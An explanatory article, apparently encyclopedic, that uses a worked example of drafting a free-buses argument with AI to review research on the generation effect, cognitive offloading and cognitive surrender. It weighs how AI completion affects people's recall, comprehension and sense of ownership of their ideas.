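# Does Letting AI Finish Half-Formed Ideas Weaken Understanding and Ownership of Them?

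## What it means to let an AI finish an idea

AI completion means giving an AI model an unfinished idea and getting back a finished one. The person supplies an outline, a hunch or the start of an argument, and the model supplies the missing reasoning, detail or wording. The model is nearly always a large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots. Psychologists have long studied what people remember of things they worked out for themselves, and what happens when they rely on notes and devices instead. Researchers now do similar studies of people who write, brainstorm and program with AI, to find out whether they still remember the idea, understand it and think of it as theirs.

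In its advice to people who use AI at work, the University of Iowa (2026) noted that many of them rely on it to clean up rough ideas, half-finished emails and unorganized notes. The university also warned that the smoother draft can start to feel like evidence that the idea was sound.

### The free-buses argument

Suppose Ruth thinks city buses should be free. (New York is debating this, and Tissera (2026) reported in *Mamdani’s EDC is bullish on free buses* that the city's Economic Development Corporation expects the policy to help the economy.) Ruth has two reasons. Poorer riders would keep the money they now spend on fares, and buses would spend less time at stops because nobody would have to pay at the door. Both reasons are reasonable, and transit agencies also give them, according to the National Academies' *Fare-Free Transit Evaluation Framework* (2023), a review of American practice.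 But Ruth has no idea what the policy would cost or how to answer anyone who objects.

She types her conclusion and her two reasons into a chat window and asks for a persuasive page. The AI's page includes a passage on costs. The city would lose its fare revenue. *Fare free transit is great, but reliable services are better* (2025), an article by the advocacy group Transportation for America, puts fares at 13 percent of operating spending for the average US agency in 2024 and 33 percent for Miami-Dade. More riders would require more buses and drivers. Federal rules would also require the city to stop charging for paratransit, the separate service for disabled riders, and demand for it might then exceed what the city can provide.

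The page also raises three objections and replies to each:

- Riders may care more about frequent service, and might prefer a $2 bus every eight minutes to a free one every half hour. The reply cites Aubagne in France, where the region gave up €1.6 million in fares, brought in a tax on large businesses that raises about €5.7 million, and improved the service.
- Free buses would be crowded. The reply is that passengers could board through every door, which saves time at stops.
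- Free fares do little to reduce driving unless driving also gets more expensive. The reply concedes this and rests the case on poorer riders.

| Part of the page | Idea from | Wording from |
|---|---|---|
| Buses should be free | Ruth | AI |
| Poorer riders save money | Ruth | AI |
| Buses load faster | Ruth | AI |
| Three costs | AI | AI |
| Three objections | AI | AI |
| Three replies | AI | AI |
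| Order and emphasis | AI | AI |

The AI wrote every sentence, which might not matter much by itself. In *Who Owns the Argument?*, an essay on writing with AI, Grawitch describes a continuum between handing over "translation" (the writer has made the judgments and wants help putting them into prose) and handing over "substance" (the claims, the structure of the reasoning, the conclusions). The AI translated Ruth's own two reasons but supplied the substance for nearly everything else, including the decision to give up the point about driving, which is a judgment about what her argument is for. Grawitch allows that a writer can take the substance back afterwards by questioning and revising it. Ruth reads the page once, likes it, and sends it to her city council member without doing either.

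### Four questions, a week later

A week later the council member's office rings to talk about it.

Retention is what a person can still recall after a stated delay. People usually remember material they produced themselves better than material they only read, a well-established finding known as the generation effect. *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning* explains that the material produced can range from the end of a word to the solution to a problem. Ruth produced two reasons and read the rest of the argument, so her retention of it will probably be patchy.

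Ruth also skipped some work by leaving the search for costs and objections to the AI. This is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a note or an AI model, to reduce the mental work that a task demands. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives simple examples, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Searching for costs and objections takes much more thinking than remembering an appointment.

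To explain and defend the argument, Ruth has to comprehend it. Comprehension means being able to say why something holds or works, predict what a change would do, and find errors in it. Suppose the caller asks what happens if the city replaces the fares with a sales tax. Poorer people would then pay back some of what they save, so the funding plan can undo Ruth's first reason. That link isn't on the page, so she would have to make it herself. Or suppose the caller points out that boarding through every door saves time but makes no extra room inside the bus, so the reply about crowding does not answer the objection. Someone who understood the page would have caught that before sending it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, test programmers similarly, by planting errors in code and timing how long people take to find them.

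To say which parts were hers, Ruth needs source memory, which is memory of where an idea or text came from rather than of the idea or text itself (item memory). *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* gives the example of a diner who remembers enjoying a dish but must also remember the restaurant to eat it again. With AI, the idea and the wording can come from different sources, so Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) ask about each separately in *The AI Memory Gap*. Ruth may well overestimate her share of the work, since Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* that users tend to do so.

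Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, regardless of who legally owns it or who contributed what. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in *The State of Psychological Ownership*, apply the term to immaterial things as well as objects, so it can cover an argument. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), the feeling can come from controlling the thing, knowing it closely and putting effort into it.

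The four answers need not agree. Ruth might recite all three objections with their replies and still have nothing to say about the sales tax. Grawitch sees something like this in his teaching, where students hand in polished arguments that they cannot explain, defend or revise. Ruth might instead forget Aubagne but rebuild the reply from its logic (find new money, spend some of it on service), which would show poor recall but decent comprehension. Or she might know the page by heart but believe that the paratransit point was her own. *Control the source* notes that frontal-lobe damage can impair source memory while leaving item memory almost intact, which is an extreme version of that split.

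People's sense of owning a text can also differ from the record of who wrote it. Ruth may know that the AI wrote the passage on costs and still feel that the page is hers, because she has believed its conclusion for years. People also sometimes claim authorship of AI text that does not feel like their own. Careful experimenters therefore ask more than one question about ownership. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) uses three measures: whom the students would credit as author, what percentage of the code they consider theirs, and a questionnaire on how strongly they feel they own it.

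Ruth's page is low stakes, but the same four questions matter more when the finished work is a medical report or payroll software and someone has to catch the AI's mistakes. Oversight capacity is people's ability to notice, understand, judge and correct what an AI system has produced or done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overseer who intervenes needs enough understanding to recognize that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. Ruth has the control, since she can delete any sentence, but she may lack the understanding. Software researchers call this shortfall cognitive debt, the gap between how well people understand work they are responsible for and how well they need to understand it to maintain or check it.

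### Compared with what?

Whether using AI to finish the argument weakened Ruth's understanding or ownership of it depends on what she would have done otherwise. She might have finished it alone, or read and adopted somebody else's argument for free buses. She might also have dropped the idea, which is perhaps most likely for a busy person with a half-formed opinion.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the choice matters. The AI's page makes eleven points (two reasons, three costs, three objections, three replies), and a week later Ruth recalls six of them. Working alone, she would have come up with four points and recalled three. If she had read an equally long page by a stranger, she would have recalled four points. If she had dropped the idea, she would still have her two original reasons.

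With AI completion, Ruth recalls 55 percent of her argument instead of the 75 percent she would have recalled after finishing alone, but she recalls twice as many points. She also recalls two more points than if she had read the stranger's page, and four more than if she had dropped the idea. All of these comparisons describe the same woman and the same page, so a headline saying that AI "harms memory" is incomplete unless it names the alternative. The alternatives could easily rank differently on comprehension than on recall. Finishing alone would also have taken Ruth longer, so a full comparison would include whatever she did with the hours she saved.

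The right comparison also depends on the person. A student with an essay due had to finish it somehow, so the relevant comparison for her is with working alone. Most experiments make this comparison because it is the easiest to set up. Oertel and colleagues come close to covering two of the three comparisons. Each participant wrote one piece of code alone and another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third task. They then looked for planted errors in their own code, the AI-assisted code and a stranger's solution to the third task. The participants had not seen the stranger's solution before, so this is a little different from testing them on work they had read a week earlier. Dropping the idea is hard to study because people who do so leave nothing to test them on.

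### Reading the numbers

Cohen's *d* measures the gap between two group averages in units of the spread within the groups. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. If people who worked alone recall 12 points on average, people who used AI recall 10, and the standard deviation in each group is 4, then

$$d = \frac{12 - 10}{4} = 0.5.$$

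By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A medium effect still leaves a lot of overlap between the groups. If scores are bell-shaped, the average person in the better group scores higher than only about 69 percent of the other group. Some papers report Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a slight correction for small samples. With 20 people in each group, a *d* of 0.50 becomes a *g* of 0.49.

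An odds ratio compares two odds, where the odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose people name the right source 80 percent of the time after working alone and 50 percent of the time after using AI. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 after working alone and 0.5/0.5 = 1 after using AI, so the odds ratio is 1/4, or 0.25. A paper can correctly report this as a 75 percent fall in the odds. Right answers fell from 80 in a hundred to 50, which is a smaller drop than the "75 percent fewer right answers" that readers tend to take from such a report. Readers need the percentages to judge the size of the drop, because the same ratio of 0.25 would bring people who started at 95 percent down only to about 83 percent.

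In a between-subjects experiment, each person works in only one condition. For example, 20 of 40 volunteers might finish the bus argument alone and the other 20 with AI. Kewenig and colleagues used this design, giving 153 people an AI writing tool with added planning prompts and 144 people the same tool without them. In a within-subjects experiment, each person works in every condition. Zindulka and colleagues had each of their 184 participants work with and without AI, both when thinking up ideas and when writing them out. The advantage of this design is that it compares each person with themselves. If three people score 18, 12 and 6 alone and 16, 10 and 4 with AI, it is easy to see that each lost two points. If the two conditions had different people in them, differences of up to twelve points between individuals could easily hide a two-point loss.

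The drawback is that one condition can distort the results of the next. People who have just taken a surprise memory test will study harder the next time, so Oertel and colleagues did not tell participants about the error hunt until the programming was over.

Researchers preregister a study by putting their hypotheses and planned analysis on record before they collect the data. If a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes, AI affects none of them, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the team had to name one main outcome in advance, the chance of a false alarm on that outcome would be 5 percent. Zindulka and colleagues preregistered their experiment. Kewenig and colleagues say they did not, which is a reason to want a replication but doesn't prove them wrong.

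### Old models, short tasks

Most of the experiments used weaker models than those of late 2026, and most of the tasks were short. Zindulka and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, with ideas of about three words and elaborations of about a sentence. Oertel and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, a small model, on their own machines with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each of their tasks was to write a single method (a short, self-contained block of code). Kewenig and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.3, and tasks that took people about 11 to 28 minutes on average.

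It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Oertel and colleagues set a grade calculator as one task, and their model got it wrong on the first attempt in all ten trial runs, so a participant who used the model had to get involved. Grawitch argues that such flaws used to keep people thinking, and that better output lets them stop earlier. If he is right, experiments with older models understate the losses. But a stronger model can also give Ruth a better explanation of the sales-tax problem if she asks for one.

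## Why producing an idea helps people remember it

Ruth thought of two of the eleven points on her page and only read the other nine. Psychologists have compared producing with reading since the 1970s, mostly using single words. The comparison is fair because one person can produce the word *fast* while another reads it, and both then take the same memory test.

### The 1978 experiments

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, examined whether the common belief in learning by doing was justified. The earlier evidence was scattered, and some of it was biased against reading. In some studies, people could produce any words they liked, and they may well have chosen words that were easy to remember.

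Slamecka and Graf therefore gave their students almost no choice of word. In the generate condition, a card showed a cue word and the first letter of its partner, such as *rapid–f*. The student also knew the rule linking the two words, in this case that they were synonyms, so nearly everyone would say *fast*. In the read condition, the card showed both words, *rapid–fast*. The five rules were associates (*lamp–light*), members of a category (*ruby–diamond*), opposites (*long–short*), synonyms (*sea–ocean*) and rhymes (*save–cave*). Students in both conditions said both words aloud, usually with four seconds per card.

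| Experiment | Students | Memory test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Pick the partner word out of three | Generated words did better under all five rules |
| 2 | 12 | The same, with no warning for some students | Generated words did better, with or without a warning |
| 3 | 24 | Pick the partner, or the cue, out of three rhymes | Generated partners did better, but their cues did not |
| 4 | 12 | Write down every partner word, over five rounds | Generated words did better, by less in the last two rounds |
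| 5 | 24 | Fill in the missing partner, or the missing cue, over five rounds | Partners: 68% generated, 61% read. Cues: 53% and 51% |

Experiment 3 matters most for AI completion because it suggests that generating a word does more than make people pay attention to the whole card. Students had to attend to *save* to produce *cave*, yet generating the partners didn't help them recognize the cues. Experiment 5 pointed the same way, but the difference between partners and cues was too small to be statistically reliable, and Slamecka and Graf didn't draw a firm conclusion. Both experiments used only rhymes.

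In all five experiments, the experimenter supplied the opening and the student completed it. AI completion reverses these roles, so Ruth supplied the opening (free buses, and two reasons for them) and the AI completed it. If people remember what they produce better than what they read, Ruth should remember her opening better than the costs, objections and replies, even though the AI built those on her idea. This is an inference, because Slamecka and Graf never tested people who wrote a cue and then read someone else's completion of it.

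### How large the benefit is

A meta-analysis by Bertsch and colleagues (2007) pooled the results of 86 studies and found an average generation effect of about 0.40 standard deviations, which is between small and medium. Across 310 experiments published between 1978 and 2019, people remembered about 10 percentage points more of what they generated than of what they read.

That figure is probably a little high. The advantage was about 14 points in the smallest experiments (8 people per condition) and 8 points in the largest (120 people), which is what you would expect if small studies that found nothing tended to stay unpublished. Extrapolating to a study of unlimited size still gives an advantage of about 8 points.

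Some conditions make the effect larger, and two of them apply to Ruth. The advantage grows by roughly 7 points when the test comes more than a day later, because people forget what they read faster than what they produced. It is also larger when people don't expect a test, because expecting one makes them read more carefully, but they remember words they generated about equally well whether or not they expect it. Ruth's phone call came after a week, and she didn't expect it. Her age would matter less, since younger and older adults show effects of similar size.

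People also recalled more of what they had produced when the task constrained the answer less. *Open–____* with no rule leaves a person fairly free. Adding the rule "give the opposite" narrows the choice, and adding the letters *cl* nearly determines the answer. The difference disappeared when people only had to recognize the word, and the researchers who sorted the old experiments into these levels of constraint agreed only moderately about which task belonged where. Ruth chose her own two reasons with no rule and no first letters, so she should recall them especially well. But she would probably remember them anyway, because she already believed them. Slamecka and Graf designed their cards to avoid this unfairness, which is harder to avoid in an experiment where people write real arguments.

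### Three explanations, and what they imply for Ruth

Effort does not explain well why producing something helps people remember it. Difficult generating tasks gave a 17-point advantage over reading, and easy ones gave an 18-point advantage. Psychologists have therefore looked at the kind of thinking people do when they generate, rather than the amount.

One explanation is that generating makes people think about meaning. To get from *rapid* to *fast*, a person has to think about what *rapid* means, and related words come to mind on the way. Those connections later provide more routes back to *fast*. The theory predicts no benefit for material without meaning, and the pooled experiments show an advantage of 13 points for words, 21 for numbers and essentially none for made-up words like *dand*. Slamecka and Graf were nonetheless doubtful. A student has to think about the cue at least as much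 as about the partner, yet the cue gained nothing in their third experiment, and rhymes showed as strong an effect as synonyms. (Later experiments did find a weaker effect for rhymes.)

Ruth thought about fares, budgets and people she knows to arrive at the idea that poorer riders save money, so on this theory she will remember it. The federal rule about paratransit connects to very little she has thought about. But if the theory is right, the benefit comes from thinking rather than typing, so she could also have gained a good deal by reading the AI's page slowly and relating it to what she knew.

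A more elaborate explanation distinguishes two kinds of processing that generating might improve. Item-specific processing concerns what sets one item apart from others, and relational processing concerns how items connect. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) compared cued recall, where people see a cue and supply its partner, with free recall, where they write down all the words they can remember. No single mechanism could explain how the size of the generation effect varied across the tests, so they concluded that generating strengthens memory for both the word itself and its link to the cue. Later work added a third factor, the links among all the items on a list. The pooled advantage of generating is about 14 points for recognition, 13 for cued recall and a little under 10 for free recall, which suggests that generating strengthens the links across a list least.

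Ruth linked each of her reasons to her conclusion, but the AI linked each objection to its reply. If the caller asks whether free buses would be crowded, that question is her cue to recall the reply, but she has never had to get from one to the other herself. She may remember that the page dealt with crowding but forget how.

The remaining explanation, which psychologists call transfer-appropriate processing, is that people remember better when the test requires the kind of thinking they did while studying. For example, people who generated words were about 8 points better at remembering details related to meaning or circumstances, such as where they had encountered a word, although generating a word can also blur the memory of who supplied it. People who read the words were about 5 points better at remembering visual details, such as the color of the letters.

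Ruth's phone call tests whether she can produce answers, and she has practiced producing only two. She would be better prepared for a test that resembles reading, such as recognizing a sentence from the page. But in the word experiments, the generation effect was larger for recognition than for free recall, so multiple-choice tests may not always understate what AI users have lost.

### When the effect shrinks or reverses

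Most of Slamecka and Graf's students generated some words and read others, and mixing the two makes generating look better. The pooled advantage of generating is 14 points when the same people do both and 7 points when different people do each. Hirshman and Bjork attributed part of the difference to competition, because people pay more attention to the words they generate and recalling some words can interfere with recalling others. Slamecka and Graf had checked for this interference in their fourth experiment and found that students did not recall the generated words any earlier than the words they read.

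In free recall, the benefit can disappear when people either generate a whole list or read a whole list. Matuschak's research notes, *Generation effect*, quote a review of such experiments by Karpicke and Zaromb (2010). People often recalled both kinds of list equally well, and sometimes recalled more from the list they had read. Karpicke and Zaromb attribute this to generating, which focuses people on one item at a time and away from the items before and after it. People often use a list's order to recall it, so paying less attention to the order makes recall harder. The disadvantage may not last. In one experiment with whole lists, readers recalled more at first but lost their lead over the next two days because they forgot more.

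Ruth's page is more like a mixed list, so remembering her own two reasons could make her less likely to remember the AI's nine points. The research on order is harder to apply. Order matters much more in an argument than in a word list, because a reply makes little sense before the objection it answers. For the same reason, someone who understands the argument can work out its order again, which is impossible with twenty unrelated words.

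The benefit of generating something also depends on whether it is meaningful to the person. Gardiner and Hampton (1985) found a generation effect for familiar compounds such as *cheesecake* but not for unfamiliar ones such as *cheese ketchup*. They concluded that the parts must form a unit for the person who produces them. Generating can still help with new material, as it did in *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition*, where people learned made-up words by associating them with common English nouns. So Ruth would gain little from producing the word *paratransit* from its first few letters if it meant nothing to her, and probably more if she connected it to a neighbor who uses the service.

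### Wrong guesses can help too

Ruth might object that she couldn't have produced the costs herself because she didn't know them. Slamecka and Graf wondered about this case and suggested testing whether people remember a word better when they fail to generate it and then see it than when they only read it.

Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009), in *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, made sure that people would fail to produce the right answer. In two of their six experiments, they mixed real trivia questions with invented ones that nobody could answer, such as "What peace treaty ended the Calumet War?" There was no such war, but the supposed answer was the Harris Treaty. In the other four experiments, people saw a word such as *frog* and tried to guess a weakly related partner, *pond*. About 97 percent of guesses were wrong (*toad*, for instance), and the researchers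 excluded the correct ones.

People who guessed an answer and then immediately saw the correct one remembered it better than people who spent the same total time reading the question and answer together. In another experiment with the invented questions, those who guessed did as well as people who had more than twice as long to study the answer. The advantage with the word pairs was still there a day later.

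A wrong guess may help people remember the correct answer only if that answer follows soon. Hays, Kornell and Bjork (2012), in *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study*, gave 70 students 60 word pairs and varied the gap between the failed guess and the answer. Students remembered a pair better when they guessed wrong and saw the answer immediately than when they saw the pair twice in a row. With a gap of about nine and a half minutes, guessing was less effective than seeing the pair twice with the same gap. In a second experiment, guessing with a delayed answer was as effective as seeing the pair just once, so the failed guess had neither helped nor harmed. The researchers suggest that a guess brings related ideas to mind, and that the answer has to arrive while those ideas are still active.

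Some results don't fit that explanation. When Hays and colleagues reversed the final test, so that students saw *pond* and had to supply *frog*, a failed guess helped even with the delay. In Richland, Kornell and Kao's *The pretesting effect* (2009), people tried to answer questions about an essay on vision before reading it, and this helped even though several minutes separated the questions from the answers. Failed guesses can also do harm. *Testing unsuccessfully* (2012) reports that even with an immediate answer, the result depends partly on whether the wrong guess helps the person get to the right one. *Toad* could help someone get to *pond* in a way that a completely unrelated guess would not.

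Chatbots reply quickly, which fits the favorable case well. Ruth could have spent a minute listing the likely costs of free buses before pressing enter. If she had guessed extra fuel, her guess would have been incomplete, but close enough to extra buses and drivers to help her remember them when the answer appeared a few seconds later. Other researchers have since tried asking people to think before they consult an AI.

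### From remembering words to understanding ideas

A student can remember that *fast* was paired with *rapid* without learning anything about speed. Comprehension requires more, so remembering word pairs is very different from understanding Ruth's argument.

Schindler (2023) pooled experiments in which people generated parts of a longer text instead of just reading it, and found an average benefit of *g* = 0.41, about the same as Bertsch and colleagues found for simpler material. Spending more time on the text did not explain the benefit.

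Research on self-explanation, or explaining material to oneself while studying it, including steps the author left out, bears more directly on comprehension. In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues asked college students who had been learning from four chapters of a physics textbook to talk aloud as they studied worked examples of mechanics problems. The students later solved problems on their own. Those who did well had explained much more to themselves while studying the examples, working out when each step of a solution applied and connecting it to the principles in the text. According to a follow-up analysis, *The Content of Self-Explanations*, students used these explanations to fill gaps in their understanding of the principles.

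The original study had only eight participants, as Matuschak notes in *Chi et al*. The researchers also only observed who explained more, so perhaps better students explain more and would have solved the problems anyway.

LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* tested whether students benefit from producing an explanation or just from having one, which an AI could supply. It compared explaining an example to oneself with reading a ready-made explanation, and the preliminary results favored self-explaining. Chi and Bassok, in *Learning from examples via self explanations*, also found that students learned more when their explanations were accurate and complete, so producing a confident but wrong explanation helps little.

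Self-explanation, unlike the generation effect, starts with something that another person has already finished, which is encouraging for AI users. Ruth could have asked herself why boarding through every door would relieve crowding, or who would pay a sales tax that replaced the fares, and she might then have found the caller's two problems herself. But the AI's page did not require her to ask these questions.

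### When a finished example teaches better

Many experiments have found that novices learn more from studying worked examples, which are problems shown with their full step-by-step solutions, than from solving the same problems unaided. This worked-example effect seems to contradict the generation effect.

Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015), in *The worked example effect, the generation effect, and element interactivity*, argue that the two effects apply to different material. Element interactivity is the number of things a person must keep in mind at once because they depend on each other. It is one for a list of chemical symbols, since each symbol can be memorized separately. For a beginner, solving *x* + 5 = 8 involves about nine elements: the five symbols, and four facts about how they relate (5 is added to *x*, subtracting 5 removes it, the same must happen on both sides, and this solves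 the problem). An expert sees the whole problem as one familiar pattern. Beginners who try to solve complicated problems use most of their limited attention to search for the next step, which leaves little for learning from the problem.

Chen and colleagues tested this with ten-year-olds at a school in Chengdu, 33 of whom completed the experiment. The simple material was eleven geometry formulae, which the children studied for ten minutes. Half then tried to write them out and half studied them again. Those who wrote them out remembered more on the final test (*d* = 0.96). Four hours later, the children worked on finding the areas of composite shapes, a task with about 20 interacting elements. One group received two worked examples, each followed by a similar problem to solve. The other group had to solve all four problems alone. The group with the worked examples did better on new problems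 (*d* = 0.65).

The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 36 thirteen-year-olds who had learned the material a year earlier. For these students, the composite shapes involved only about three elements, and producing the answers was better for both kinds of material. In another experiment, with sixth-year primary pupils, the better method also depended on complexity.

The theory fits these results well, but the experiments can't establish it on their own. The children took a memory test on the simple material and a problem-solving test on the complex material, so the type of test could explain some of the difference. The researchers did not measure mental load because they thought children of this age might not rate it reliably. The children who "generated" formulae had just seen them, so they were practicing recall. Karpicke and Zaromb treat recall as distinct from generating, and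 in their experiments people who tried to recall words learned more than people who generated them.

Ruth knows a lot about why she wants free buses but very little about how a city pays for them. Funding is also complicated, because fares, taxes, ridership and service all affect each other. If she had tried to work it out alone, she might have spent an evening confused. A good explanation from an AI could teach her more, as long as she studies it. The children in Chengdu had ten minutes for their examples and problems, and had to solve a similar problem right after each example, whereas Ruth read her page once and sent it. A transit planner already understands funding, and would probably learn more by drafting that section herself.

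### What this predicts for AI completion

A week later, Ruth should recall her own two reasons better than the nine points the AI gave her. The difference will probably be larger than the 8-to-10-point gap typical of the word experiments, because the test is delayed and unexpected. She should have particular trouble connecting points that the AI connected for her. Guessing the costs just before reading them would have helped her remember them, and explaining the replies to herself would have helped her understand them. On topics completely new to her, studying the AI's reasoning may have been better than struggling alone.

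The predictions get weaker the more Ruth interacts with the AI. The students with the index cards could not reject *fast*, ask for three alternatives and combine two of them. People often do this with AI drafts, and it isn't clear whether choosing and editing count as producing, reading, or something in between.

The word experiments also use the same material in both conditions, whereas an AI adds material. Ruth can therefore show a full generation effect and still remember more points than if she had finished alone. The experiments don't show how many of the extra points she could explain over the phone.

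## What people gain and lose when they offload thinking

Ruth's page would have taken her an evening to write, and the AI produced it in under a minute. Psychologists who study cognitive offloading measure how well people do while they have help and how well they do later without it.

### Why people offload

In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert reviewed research on what leads people to offload and how it affects their thinking. People offload more when a task would be hard to do in their heads, but their beliefs about their own mental abilities also matter. Someone going shopping, for example, judges whether she would remember six items without a list. Psychologists call this kind of judgment metacognition, and it can be wrong. The review's key points, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, include the warning that such mistakes may lead people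 to offload badly. Gilbert gave Nautilus the example of a person who trusts their memory too much, sets no reminder and forgets to take their medication.

In the four experiments of *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, people learned word pairs and could save some on a computer. They saved the hardest ones. At the test, those with less confidence in their memory were more likely to look at the saved copy. *Offloading items from memory* describes earlier work by Gilbert in which people who rated their memory lower offloaded more, even though their ratings did not predict how much they actually remembered. According to the research reviewed in *Get the unbalance right*, people also tend to offload more than they need to, and they offload more if an experimenter has previously let them.

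Ruth thought she couldn't work out what free buses would cost, and she was probably right. But she rides the bus, and with a few minutes' thought she might well have come up with the objection that riders care more about frequent service. She never found out whether she could, because she asked the AI for the costs and the objections in the same message.

### Copying pictures from a screen

In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) ran three experiments with 172 students each, using a task that makes offloading easy to count. Each student saw 12 everyday objects arranged in one window on a tablet and had to rebuild the arrangement in another window, with only one window visible at a time. The student could study the model and place many objects from memory, or glance at it, place a few, and go back for another look. Going back counts as offloading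 because the student relies on the screen instead of memory.

In the first experiment, half of the students had to wait two seconds whenever they reopened the model. The delay led them to open it less often, 2.3 times per arrangement instead of 3.6. The students who didn't have to wait finished faster (49 seconds against 55, excluding the waits) and made no more mistakes. But on a surprise memory test afterward, these students, who had offloaded more, put 5.9 of the 12 objects back in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the others. The students who had to wait could have used those seconds to rehearse, but a follow-up analysis suggested that the difference in memory came mostly from how much people offloaded.

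In the second experiment, the researchers warned half of the students about the memory test. Those students reopened the model less often and remembered more.

In the third, the researchers made half the students copy one object at a time, so they had to reopen the model at least 12 times. Again, half the students knew about the test. The table shows how many of the 12 objects the students later put back in the right place.

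| | No warning | Warned of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose how to copy | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Forced to copy one object at a time | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Forced offloading severely impaired memory when students had no warning, but a warning nearly made up for the loss. Students who were offloading as much as possible had spare attention, which those who meant to learn could use for learning. These students also took longer, about 45 seconds per arrangement compared with 35 for the unwarned students who copied one object at a time, so learning used up the time that the easier method had saved.

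It isn't clear how much intending to remember helps. When students could choose how to copy, the warning made a reliable difference in the second experiment but not in the third. Grinschgl and colleagues speculate that people may find it hard to hold several objects in mind while memorizing the whole arrangement.

Ruth's situation was most like that of the students who copied one object at a time and weren't warned about the memory test. She did not have to hold any of the nine new points in mind, and she did not know that anyone would ask her about them. If she had expected the phone call, she could have studied the page and still finished sooner than if she had written it herself. But the students only had to remember positions in a grid, so these experiments can't show how well she would have understood the replies.

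### Search engines and saved files

People worried about search engines before chatbots. In 2011, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up later. In *Doom Researching*, Adhikari (2026) summarizes the finding as showing that they may remember where to find the information better than the information itself.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that parts of the paper have repeatedly failed to replicate, including in the Social Sciences Replication Project, which reran experiments from two leading journals. They cite the paper as history rather than as evidence. The project reran only the experiment on whether hard questions make people think of computers, so that failed replication doesn't settle the question about memory. Grinschgl and colleagues describe a more recent experiment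 that supports the original idea. Everyone studied word lists the same way, but people who expected to have the list at the test remembered fewer words.

Offloading can also help memory. Storm and Stone (2015) had people study two computer files of words, one after the other. People remembered the second file better if they had saved the first, presumably because they could stop trying to remember it. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or when the first file was too short to interfere with remembering the second.

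In the same way, Ruth could have let the AI keep track of the paratransit rules while she worked out who would pay for free buses. She would have remembered less about the rules but understood more about the funding. But she didn't use the attention she had saved.

### From arithmetic to reasoning

People usually cite the calculator as a reassuring precedent. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of classroom research, covering 79 and 54 studies, that found calculators improved students' mathematical skills. The older one, by Hembree and Dessart (1986), found that average students improved even at pencil-and-paper math, except in fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills.

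AI may be different because it can take over more of the work. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues point out in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) that a student who multiplies on a calculator still has to plan the solution and judge whether the result makes sense, while a student who pastes the whole problem into a chatbot does neither. Margondai and colleagues find this argument plausible but consider it a hypothesis with limited support so far.

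In ordinary offloading, people delegate a limited subtask and keep control of the reasoning. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for a more complete handover, in which a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny.

Shaw and Nave tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven of these puzzles alone, and 238 could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

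People working alone got 46 percent of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71 percent right when its answer was correct and about 32 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 percent of the time.

In a second experiment, a 30-second limit made everyone less accurate, but people who used the chatbot still did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. In a third, some people earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for people who had neither the money nor the feedback. So people can check answers more carefully when they have a reason to, but even this group accepted most of the wrong ones. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more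 were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

These results show that people relied on the chatbot, but they don't measure how hard people thought first. Someone could have read its explanation carefully and still believed it. Relying on a chatbot is also reasonable if it is nearly always right, and people couldn't have known that the researchers had rigged this one. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice, and Shaw told TIME (2026) that AI is suitable for structured tasks like coding.

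Ruth accepted a funding plan after reading it once, which is much closer to surrender than to offloading. She would probably have accepted a worse plan just as readily. She would have been offloading if she had asked what share of a city's bus budget comes from fares and then worked out for herself how to replace the money.

The number of messages a person sends to a chatbot doesn't show how much of their thinking they offload. *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing* (Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues, 2026) examined how 97 university students used a chatbot to write an essay based on two opposing texts. In some prompts, students did part of the thinking themselves, such as by stating what the main ideas seemed to be and asking whether that was right. Other prompts simply asked for a 300-word synthesis. A student who sends ten prompts of the first kind may well think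 more than one who sends a single prompt of the second. The study did not compare how much the students learned.

### When the AI goes away

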